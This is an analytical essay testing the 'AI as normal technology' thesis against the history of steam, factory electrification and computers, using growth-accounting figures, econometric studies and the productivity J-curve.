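# Historical technology diffusion as evidence that AI is a normal technology

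## The normal-technology view and what it takes from history

The normal-technology view holds that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful technology of the same broad kind as electricity or the internet, and that its effects on society will arrive over decades because people and institutions take that long to change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They offered it as an alternative to the idea that AI is on its way to superintelligence, meaning a highly autonomous system far beyond human abilities. *AI 2027*, a prominent statement of that idea published two weeks earlier, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research inside a laboratory and improve very quickly.

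The normal-technology view uses "normal", a slightly unfortunate word, to describe how AI reaches society, not the size of its effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and rejected the label of AI sceptic. On this account, past technological revolutions show that adoption (one user's or firm's decision to use a technology) and diffusion (the spread of its use through society) are slow and uncertain, and that institutions shape both.

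Narayanan and Kapoor intend "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They think people can and should keep AI as a tool under human control, so they also want some of the slowness they expect. A record of how fast factories changed may support a forecast about hospitals, but it isn't evidence of how fast hospitals should change.

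Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduced the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain connects gains in AI capability to effects on society. In their view, benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI (make it available for use), not when they develop it. This gives people many points at which to steer the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who accepts this picture accepts the thesis, which they called "a very weak claim".

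The claim that the process is a sequence of steps is much weaker than the essay's forecast that it will take decades. Someone could accept every step and still expect the whole process to take six years. The forecast also depends on how long the steps take, which the historical evidence is supposed to show.

The latest restatement came in November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Its founders state four theses:

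- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change will hold back the transformation of society more than the speed of progress in capabilities.
- Existing institutions give stability in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform.
- Managing the risks takes many kinds of defence. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is only one of them, and society's resilience is the one that people most neglect.

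None of the four gives a number of years. The founders also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Their example is medicine. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so the trials become the bottleneck that limits the whole process. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and ask how to make the trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. The question is sensible, but it is in slight tension with a forecast drawn from the past. If reformers can ease the bottlenecks, then the delays of earlier technologies show what happened under earlier institutions, and AI could spread faster without any change in AI itself.

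### What counts as a general-purpose technology

The comparison with electricity relies on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology. Economists still use the definition that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave in *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper that became a journal article in 1995. The definition has three criteria. The technology is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input. It has an inherent potential for technical improvement, so it gets cheaper or better over a long period. It also has "innovational complementarities" with the sectors that use it, meaning that improvements in the technology make research and development in those sectors more productive, and their inventions make the technology more worth improving.

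Their main modern case was the semiconductor. It performs one generic function, binary logic, which turned out to be able to replace many kinds of mechanical parts. Few people would once have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a job for a computer. Logic circuits often do such jobs very inefficiently, judged by the number of components they use, but components became so cheap that this stopped mattering. A kilobit of memory cost more than four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent by the time the two economists were writing.

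The third criterion gives a reason for delay. A chip maker and its customers each gain from inventions the other has yet to make. If they deal with each other only through the market, each invests less than would be best for both, and innovation comes what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call "too little, too late". Progress can be slower still when each side knows little about what the other is about to invent.

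"Late" here means later than would be best for society as a whole, and doesn't imply a delay of forty years or any other specific length. A technology could meet all three criteria and still spread through an economy in a decade. So putting AI in this class gives some reason to expect coordination problems, but any estimate of how long adoption will take has to come from the histories of earlier technologies in the class.

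### Four stages, followed through a coding tool

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. Diffusion covers the last two. They adapted this account from diffusion-of-innovations theory, a long-standing body of work on how new products and practices spread. In slides presented at a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan applied the four stages to AI for programming and gave each its own speed limits.

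Invention is the development of a new method or capability. The invention here is the large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text and can produce text, including computer code. Researchers measure progress at this stage with benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. One limit Narayanan names is herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd into the same few approaches. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the AI community may be worse than other scientific communities at finding new paradigms. The history of electricity provides little evidence on this point because it is a claim about AI research.

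Innovation turns a model into a product that a programmer can use at work, in this case a code editor in which the model writes and revises code. This step has to overcome what the slides call the last mile problem and the gap between capability and reliability. In a conversation written up by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that a model that can do a task may not do it every time, while people expect software to behave the same way whenever they press the same button. To find out whether a product helps, researchers run uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without it.

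Another reason to expect slow progress is that developers learn from how a technology is used. *Lab vs. Life*, which analyzes the essay and was checked in draft by Narayanan and Kapoor, contrasts chess with driving. The program AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars had to learn on real roads over two decades. If most valuable work is more like driving, because the necessary knowledge is secret or unwritten, each round of improvement has to wait until people have used the previous one.

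Programming is an awkward example of this limit because a computer can run code and check much of the result at once, which makes coding closer to chess than most office work is. The 2025 essay said that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. In July 2026, Narayanan told his Seoul audience that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly, and that their own community was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

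In early adoption, individuals start to use the product, find out what it is good for and learn to work around its faults. In the slides' example, people with an idea for a simple app now make it themselves with AI. Surveys are the natural way to measure this stage. Adoption is limited by safety and the time it takes to learn, though safety presumably matters less for a homemade app than for a program that runs a hospital ward.

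Narayanan's favourite evidence about learning is how few people used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He told O'Reilly that about a year after the models' release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. He took this to show that changing habits and learning new skills are the real bottleneck.

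One detail in the guide complicates this example. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. The increase came from a change in the product, not from users learning a new skill. At least part of what looked like slow human learning was therefore a design problem that the developer could fix on its own.

Adaptation comes last and, Narayanan told O'Reilly, takes the most time. Companies reorganise, industries change their business models and legislators sometimes have to change the law. The results should eventually appear in economic indicators such as productivity statistics. Narayanan uses software as an example. If AI could generate a large business system from a written request, it would make no sense to build one product and force thousands of companies to fit their work around it. Developers would sit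 down with each client, or even each team, and generate software for its needs. The slides call this "extreme personalization". Narayanan expects the change to take decades and says it has little to do with how fast AI capabilities improve.

The example is useful because it assumes the capability exists from the start, so any remaining delay must come from clients who have to work out what they want and from organisations that have built their routines around the old software. The guide distinguishes such collective changes from individual learning, which tends to proceed at a more predictable pace. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because modernising it takes coordination that nobody has achieved.

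Narayanan's estimate of decades relies on precedent, especially the factories that gained little from electric power until their owners reorganised production. Narayanan offers no measurement of how long companies take to replace their software. The estimate also assumes that people will go on doing the slow parts, which depends on what AI can do and can't be inferred from the factories. If an AI system could interview the client's staff, draft the requirements and move the old records across, some of the delay would shrink along with the cost of writing code.

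### The argument in steps

Narayanan and Kapoor do not present their case as a formal argument. Put into steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Past general-purpose technologies took decades to have their full effect on the economy and society.
2. The causes of the delay lay mainly in people and institutions: learning, reorganisation, regulation and law.
3. AI faces the same causes.
4. So AI's effects will also take decades, even if its capabilities rise fast.

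Steps 1 and 2 are historical, so economists and historians can investigate them without knowing anything about language models. Step 3 and the conclusion are about AI.

Step 1 is the easiest to check, although people can disagree about when a technology has reached its "full effect". Step 2 is harder because it assigns causes. Earlier technologies were still improving while people were learning to use them, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg observe that in many uses, switching to steam or electric power did not make economic sense until engines and motors had become much better for their price. To the extent that buyers were waiting for a better machine, the technology caused the delay. A technology that improved faster would then be delayed less, and estimates based on past delays would be too long.

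Step 3 requires resistance from habits, organisations and laws to be strong enough, relative to AI's usefulness and speed of improvement, to produce a delay similar in length to those of past general-purpose technologies. Hardly anyone disputes the weaker claim that AI will meet some resistance. The stronger claim is the resemblance premise, the assumption that AI is like those earlier technologies in the respects that set the speed of their diffusion.

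Narayanan and Kapoor accept one difference between AI and earlier technologies. People who got the internet at home in the 1990s first had to wait for computers to become affordable, then for faster connections and more websites, and they gained experience along the way. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of users almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing this wait has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because the harder parts, learning and reorganisation, remain. They may be right, but their estimate is a judgement about AI that can't be derived from the history of dial-up internet.

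*Lab vs. Life* raises two more ways AI might differ from earlier technologies. It might adapt itself to an existing job, where earlier technologies required people to rearrange the job around the machine. Or it might be so useful that companies which adopt it quickly outcompete the cautious ones, much as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. The analysis ends by calling the normal-technology view a bet that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

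Narayanan and Kapoor say in the essay that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. They describe what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities, so a transformation within ten years would surprise them without strictly contradicting them. Asked what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025, and they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They do make some testable predictions, for example that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. But that prediction tests how capable AI becomes and would not settle how fast it diffuses.

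They also do not predict that AI progress will stall. In the guide, they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so readers who found the thesis more convincing because GPT-5 disappointed them had misunderstood it, and a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either. The one exception they make, in a footnote, is that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In his keynote, Narayanan also defends the framework only "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives.

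With that exception, laboratory advances don't undermine the forecast as long as step 3 holds. Even if the first two steps are true of every general-purpose technology since the steam engine, they don't show how long AI will take. The forecast also needs evidence that AI faces the same causes of delay, with similar force.

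## The electrification of factories as a case history

The best-known precedent for slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed this history from what engineers and manufacturers wrote at the time. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used it to try to explain why computers had not yet shown up in the productivity statistics. He thought an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

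### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned iron or steel line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. In large plants, belts also ran up through holes in the ceilings, which could let fire spread between floors. A broken line shaft could stop work in a whole room. The system ran all day, even when few machines were in use. According to estimates Devine collected, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

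The first electric systems replaced only the engine. They required a motor and a supply of current, but nothing on the factory floor had to move. Factories probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison first sold electric power, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The current came from a dam upriver. The main savings came from using cheap water power from some distance away and, in small workshops, from doing without small, inefficient steam engines. For large plants that could not bring in cheap power, steam was usually cheaper.

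In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding argued that manufacturers should divide their machines into groups, each with its own short shaft and motor, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to use it on a large scale, with 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. Two years later, a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids to bring in power from a nearby river. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske both offered large motors to turn the line shafts. General Electric offered seventeen smaller motors, mounted on the ceiling, that would drive groups of machines and keep dirt and sparks away from the lint. The owners chose General Electric's bid, although it was the most expensive.

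Group drive let a manufacturer switch off one department while another worked overtime. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the other benefits probably mattered at least as much. A breakdown stopped one group of machines instead of the whole plant. Walls and floors no longer needed holes for belts, and many firms paid less for fire insurance. Related operations could share a shop, and buildings could take shapes that shafting had ruled out, such as the factory the Keating Wheel Company built in Connecticut in 1897, which had six wings at right angles to the main building. To get these benefits, a firm had to group machines that ran at similar speeds, and often had to rearrange the plant.

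With unit drive, each machine had its own motor. This was hard to justify by savings on power alone. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. A motor shared by a group needed only enough capacity for the group's average load plus a margin, since the machines rarely all ran at full power together. Unit drive saved energy, lubrication and the constant tightening of belts, and Devine thought it probably ended up slightly cheaper overall. But driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth, so even a large saving there hardly mattered.

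The gains came from the other changes that electric driving made possible. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, which reduced carrying. With the shafts gone, overhead cranes could run anywhere in the plant, and workers could take portable tools to a large workpiece. Machines ran at a steadier speed. Light reached places that belts had shaded, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from manufacturers who had converted and were telling engineering societies about it, so the average factory may well have gained less.

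The last step was a new kind of building. David and Wright (1999) explained in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that unit drive made it practical to build on a single storey, with the machines in a line and materials flowing from one end to the other. The walls could be lighter because they no longer supported heavy shafting, and engineers could alter one section while the rest kept running. These changes required a new plant and machines designed for motors, which toolmakers were slow to provide. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend.

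### Forty years, and then a surge

David measures electrification from 1881, when the first central power stations opened. In 1899, electric light had reached 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The motors' share passed half around 1920. Devine gives the shares by decade, along with productivity figures from the economist John Kendrick that can be compared with them.

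| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Estimates of electricity's early share of manufacturing power vary a little. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) puts it at 10% in 1900. Whichever estimate is used, the large productivity gains came after electrification began. Electricity's share more than doubled between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour rose by only 12%, slightly less than in the decade before. In the 1920s, the share rose by a similar number of percentage points, and output per hour rose by 72%.

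Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, followed the same pattern. In manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, according to David and Wright. They found the acceleration in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, so a few sectors can't account for it.

David found that productivity growth accelerated more in industries that added more electric-motor capacity. From this comparison, he tied about half of the roughly five-percentage-point rise in manufacturing's annual productivity growth to motors. The rest came from other changes, such as continuous-process production and shift work. But his estimate for motors is a statistical association. Industries installing motors in the 1920s were often also putting up new buildings and assembly lines, and his calculation doesn't separate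 the effects.

A change in the labor market also contributed to the productivity surge of the 1920s. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were emigrating to the United States. The war stopped this immigration, and Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the size of the surge to the combination of this change and electrification, which they regard as largely independent. The timing of the surge therefore depended partly on something unrelated to how long people took to learn to use electric motors.

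The account also lacks a key piece of evidence, because nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used line shafts, group drive or unit drive. Engineers were still arguing about unit drive in the 1920s, toolmakers were slow to redesign their machines, and cheap power from utilities arrived late, so Devine inferred that unit drive became the main form only after the First World War. The inference is reasonable. But the claim that redesign produced the surge, and not simply more motors, relies on timing and on what contemporaries said, because the measured shares cover motors of every kind.

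### Why owners waited

According to David, engineers clearly saw the potential of electricity by 1900, but factory owners had sensible reasons to wait. An old plant with a working steam engine still made money, and its owner would have had to scrap a serviceable building to get the full benefit of electric motors. New factory designs therefore appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment, which needed new plants anyway. In other industries, they appeared only once the old buildings wore out.

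Many owners compromised by adding motors to their existing machinery. They kept the old engines and belts as spare capacity, so they had more capital for much the same output, which lowered measured productivity. This can explain only part of the weak productivity figures, because output per unit of capital had already fallen by 30% between 1879 and 1899, when factories had hardly any motors.

The price of power also mattered. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their own motor capacity, but by 1919 they were buying it for 57%. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper to run, and alternating current could carry their output over long distances. Utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17. David and Wright stress that politics played a part, because utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments and investors put money into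 holding companies that ran regional networks. A factory owner who waited for cheaper power was therefore waiting partly for better machines and partly for new institutions. This makes the price of power hard to classify as either "technology" or "people and institutions", although the second step of the normal-technology argument depends on some such division.

Knowledge of how to lay out an electric factory was also scarce. The work took architects and electrical engineers who had done it before, and they learned site by site, so their numbers grew only as fast as firms built new plants. David adds that the firms that designed factories were small and numerous and lost staff to one another. When one firm spent money solving a design problem, its rivals were soon using the solution, so every firm had less reason to spend that money. Suppliers could ease the shortage somewhat. In 1905, the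 Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

### Did the gains really take so long?

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tested a simpler explanation for the delay: electricity was at first not worth the cost for most factories. If so, factories with access to cheap power should have benefited early.

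Water power provided a way to check. Hydroelectric plants made much cheaper electricity than most alternatives, but early on nobody could send it far at a reasonable cost, and its advantages faded beyond about 70 kilometres. Fiszbein and colleagues assembled census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. For each census year they estimated

growth in productivity since 1890 = γ × (energy use of the industry in 1890) × (hydropower nearby) + industry effect + county effect + error.

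The industry effect removes nationwide changes in an industry, such as a better way to make steel. The county effect removes advantages shared by all industries in a county, such as a good harbour. The coefficient γ then measures whether industries that use a lot of power pulled further ahead of others in counties near a hydroelectric plant than in counties without one.

Fiszbein and colleagues found that by 1900 nearby hydropower had given an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use a 4% advantage in output per worker over one at the 25th percentile. There had been no such difference in 1880. The advantage reached about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When they ignored location and compared only industries, as most earlier researchers had, the gains did not appear until 1930. They concluded that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power, not the need to reorganise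 production.

They also found signs of early reorganisation. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, energy-intensive industries near hydropower used more capital per worker, employed relatively fewer craftsmen and more production workers, and had a wider range of occupations. The mill in Columbia is consistent with this. General Electric had to design motors for it that were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any the company had made before, yet the mill was running on them in 1894.

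This is a serious challenge to the usual account, but it doesn't rule out gains from redesigning factories. If unit drive and single-storey plants raised productivity everywhere in the 1920s, power-intensive industries would have gained in counties with and without hydropower, leaving the gap between the counties, and therefore γ, unchanged. The method is good at detecting the early effects of cheap power in some places, but it can barely detect a later gain that all places shared. Since unit drive was still rare in 1900, the early gains probably came mostly from cheaper power and simpler rearrangements. Both accounts could therefore be right about different parts of the benefit.

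The early result also has weaknesses. The average industry used only 0.07 electric horsepower per worker in 1900, compared with 0.5 in 1910, so a 4% advantage is large for so little electricity, even if industries near hydropower used more. When Fiszbein and colleagues looked instead at counties that had a hydroelectric plant in 1900, the estimates were much noisier, though they still showed gains by 1920. Output per worker also rises when a firm buys more machines, whether or not it uses them better.

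Some factories reorganised within a decade where power was cheap. This makes the long delay before 1920 look less like a fixed period that people needed to adjust than it does in David's account.

### Other countries

If the American sequence were typical, other industrial countries should have gone through something like it as they electrified. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compares electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States with that in Britain, France, Germany and Japan. In the early 1920s, the latter four countries used about as much per worker as American factories had around 1907, and by the mid-1930s they had reached the American level of 1920. Price was probably one reason for the lag, since British manufacturers in 1935 paid about 50% more per unit of electricity than American ones.

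Electricity use followed a broadly similar path in the four countries, but productivity did not. Productivity growth accelerated throughout the interwar period in Britain and Japan, while in France it accelerated in the 1920s and then stagnated. German output per worker grew by 2.1% a year before the First World War and by 2.8% from 1925 to 1938, a difference too small to distinguish from the fluctuations of those years.

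Britain's experience fits poorly with the idea of a long delay between electrification and productivity gains. Its gains began in the 1920s, when its factories still used far less electricity than American ones, so either the benefits arrived much faster than in the United States or something else caused them. Ristuccia and Solomou compared 108 British manufacturing industries between 1930 and 1935 and found a correlation of only 0.22 between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker. This means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

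Five years during and just after a slump is a poor period for testing whether electricity raised productivity. If a factory has to reorganise before it benefits, its electricity use could rise in 1931 and its productivity in 1938, and the correlation would not show the connection. Other events between the wars could also distort the national comparison. France's stagnation, for instance, coincided with its attempt to stay on the gold standard. An earlier working paper by the same two economists, *Electricity Diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, found that productivity growth had accelerated with the spread of electricity in every country they studied except Germany. By 2014 they had added France and become much more doubtful that electricity had caused the acceleration.

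This evidence shows that electrifying factories does not automatically produce the American pattern of a long flat stretch followed by a ten-year surge. It does not prove that electricity did little for these countries.

### One case, several clocks

Factory electrification is good evidence that a firm can install a much better machine and gain little, because its building, other machines and staff's skills all suit the old one. The full benefit comes only after complementary investment in changing these. The history is detailed enough to make this mechanism credible, since one can follow the motor from the basement to the ceiling to the individual machine and see what changed each time. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong applies the same mechanism to AI, arguing that firms have to rebuild their workflows and can't just add a chatbot to the existing ones.

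The mechanism does not apply to every new technology. Devine notes that when American manufacturers earlier moved from water to steam, they kept the same shafts and belts and did not have to redesign their factories in a comparable way. The mechanism also doesn't determine how long a redesign takes. David warned against taking his parallel too literally. He thought the computer might meet more resistance than the dynamo in one respect, because a firm's data and procedures don't wear out as a building does, so the firm is never forced to replace them.

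The figure of forty years also depends heavily on the starting date. It runs from the first central station in 1881 to the surge of the early 1920s. But factories could not buy the alternating-current induction motor, which eventually suited them best, until Westinghouse put it on the market in 1892. Counting from then gives about thirty years. Counting from the fall in power prices after 1914–17 gives fewer than ten, some of them years of war. Each starting date is defensible, so a forecaster who applies the delay to AI has to decide whether today's models are more like the power station of 1881 or the cheap power of 1917.

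## Steam and computers in the productivity statistics

Economists use growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources, to find out whether general-purpose technologies other than electrification were also slow to raise productivity. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied this method to steam in Britain and to electricity and computers in the United States so he could compare their contributions in percentage points of growth a year.

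### How growth accounting works

The method starts from a simple model of an economy. Output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings and so on), labour L, and a term A for how productively people combine them:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The growth of A is total factor productivity growth. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists calculate it as whatever is left over once they have subtracted the growth of capital and labour:

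ΔA/A = ΔY/Y − s_K × ΔK/K − s_L × ΔL/L

Each fraction is a growth rate, and s_K and s_L are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours of work by 1%, and capital receives 30% of income. Total factor productivity growth is then 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1%.

To isolate one technology, economists separate its equipment from other capital and the industry that makes it from other industries:

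growth in output per hour = s_T × (growth in the new equipment per hour) + s_O × (growth in other capital per hour) + w_T × (productivity growth in making the new equipment) + w_R × (productivity growth in the rest of the economy).

Here s_T and s_O are shares of income, and w_T and w_R are weights based on shares of output. The technology contributes through the two terms marked T, and also through the last term if its users find better ways to work. Economists call these gains spillovers and have trouble measuring them.

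A sector's effect on national productivity growth depends heavily on its share of output. If a sector produces 2% of output and its productivity grows by 10% a year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the economy's growth. At 10% of output, it adds 1 point. So a technology can improve very fast for years and barely move the national figure because few people make or use it yet, which explains some of the delay in the statistics.

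Growth accounting measures how much a technology contributed and when, but it can't explain why the gains came late. A small contribution from steam in 1820 is equally consistent with bad engines, cheap water power or stubborn mill owners. Deciding among these explanations requires other evidence, such as prices and engineering records. Crafts also warns that the estimates are gross, meaning they don't subtract the growth that alternatives to steam would have produced. A mill owner who had not bought a steam engine might have bought a water wheel, which would also have added to growth.

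### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. By 1830, steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power in Britain, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), Crafts found that steam added very little to productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect between 1850 and 1875. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services hardly used any.

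In 1870, a horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill £7.9 a year in 1900 prices. By 1910 it cost £4.0. Crafts multiplied the £3.9 saving by the 9.659 million horsepower in use and got about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, this comes to 0.05 percentage points a year. Railways, which he counted separately, produced gains sooner. Britain's first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the country had invested the equivalent of 30% of a year's output in its railways.

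These estimates leave out spillovers, such as those from factories that steam allowed to cluster in cities. Crafts thinks spillovers from steam were negligible before 1850 and may have been much larger afterwards, so including them would strengthen his conclusion that the gains came late.

He explains the delay through the history of engineering. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Work that took 30 pounds of coal in engines before Watt's took 12.5 pounds in Watt's engine, about 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in those of the early twentieth. Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills could not run them economically until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. Until then, water power was cheaper for many users.

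Steam therefore supports the first step of the normal-technology argument, that the delay is long, but counts against the second, that people and institutions are the main cause. A mill owner who kept his water wheel in 1820 was usually right to wait for a better engine.

### The computer boom and its end

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet productivity was growing slowly, a puzzle that became known as the Solow paradox.

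Crafts thinks economists expected too much too soon. He relied mainly on estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who counted hardware, software and communications equipment together. They found that information technology added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth from 1974 to the mid-1990s, and more than twice as much in the late 1990s. Steam never contributed that much in any period Crafts examined, and electricity contributed about half as much before 1919. So computers were already adding a good deal to growth when Solow made his remark, although the overall economy was growing slowly.

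Electricity did not overtake this early contribution from computers until the 1920s, and it did so because of spillovers. David and Wright estimate that spillovers from electric motors added 2.4 points a year in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this was worth roughly 0.7 points nationally. Without these spillovers, electricity would have contributed only about 0.3 points in the 1920s.

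The figures for computers are less certain than they appear because they depend on how income and prices are measured. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who used a broader definition of income, put the contribution from using information technology at 0.32 percentage points a year for 1973–90 and 0.63 for 1995–98. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to the figure for computers, so part of their lead over steam comes from the difference in measurement.

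American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year during the boom from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019). Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the paper had comparable data. The financial crisis can't explain this, because the slowdown remains in nearly all the countries even without 2008 and 2009.

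### Do the delays get shorter?

Crafts put the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and he described the effect of computers as quite fast. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), the journal version of his study, places steam's peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) suggests that AI could affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did if computers are the better guide.

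The trend is less clear when one looks at the starting dates.

| Technology | Counting from | Large gains in the statistics | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–75 | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity, United States | First central power stations, 1881 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers, United States | First commercial computers, early 1950s | From 1995 | Over 40 years |
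| Computers, United States | First commercial microprocessor, 1971 | From 1995 | About 25 years |

Computers took about as long as electricity to produce a large productivity gain if the delay is measured from the large machines of the 1950s, but much less time if it is measured from the microprocessor. The end date is just as uncertain. Information technology was already adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, and if that counts as a large gain, the delay after the microprocessor was only a few years.

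Steam was clearly the slowest of the three, which Crafts plausibly attributes to how little people understood of the science behind it. The cost of steam power also fell far more slowly than the cost of computing. It is reasonable to expect AI to take less time than steam did. But three technologies in two countries, with dates that could be set earlier or later, are too little evidence to estimate how fast delays shrink, or to forecast whether AI will take ten years or thirty.

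### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

National statistics can't show what happened inside the firms that bought computers, so Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied individual companies. Crafts reports that they found important but delayed gains, which came when firms used computers to reorganise their work. With Timothy Bresnahan, they also found that computers were worth more to firms that had changed how they organised work and who they employed. Similarly, the factories that gained most from electric motors did so after changing their layout.

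Comparing firms that had access to the same computers at the same time gives much better evidence about causes than a national growth rate does. But the firms chose for themselves whether to reorganise, and well-managed firms may have been more likely both to reorganise and to choose useful software. If so, some of the productivity gains attributed to reorganisation were due to good management.

A firm that reorganises pays staff to design new procedures, retrain their colleagues and move records, and gets something of lasting value in return. Statisticians count a new machine as investment but leave out most of this work. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built their theory of the productivity J-curve on this omission. While firms are building these uncounted assets, measured productivity falls below its true level. Later, the assets help produce goods that statisticians do count,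 and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity.

Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. The firm buys a new technology, and for two years ten of the workers rebuild its procedures instead of making goods. This work is worth as much as the goods they would have made. In the third year all 100 workers make goods, and the firm produces 110 units.

| | Before | During each year of rebuilding | Afterwards |
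|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| New procedures built, in units of goods | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Productivity with the procedures counted | 100 | 100 | 106 |

The 10% fall is purely an effect of measurement, because the workers were producing something all along. Part of the later rise is too. The firm invested 20 units in its procedures, and if such an investment normally earns 20% a year, 4 of the 10 extra units are an ordinary return on it. That leaves a real productivity gain of 6%.

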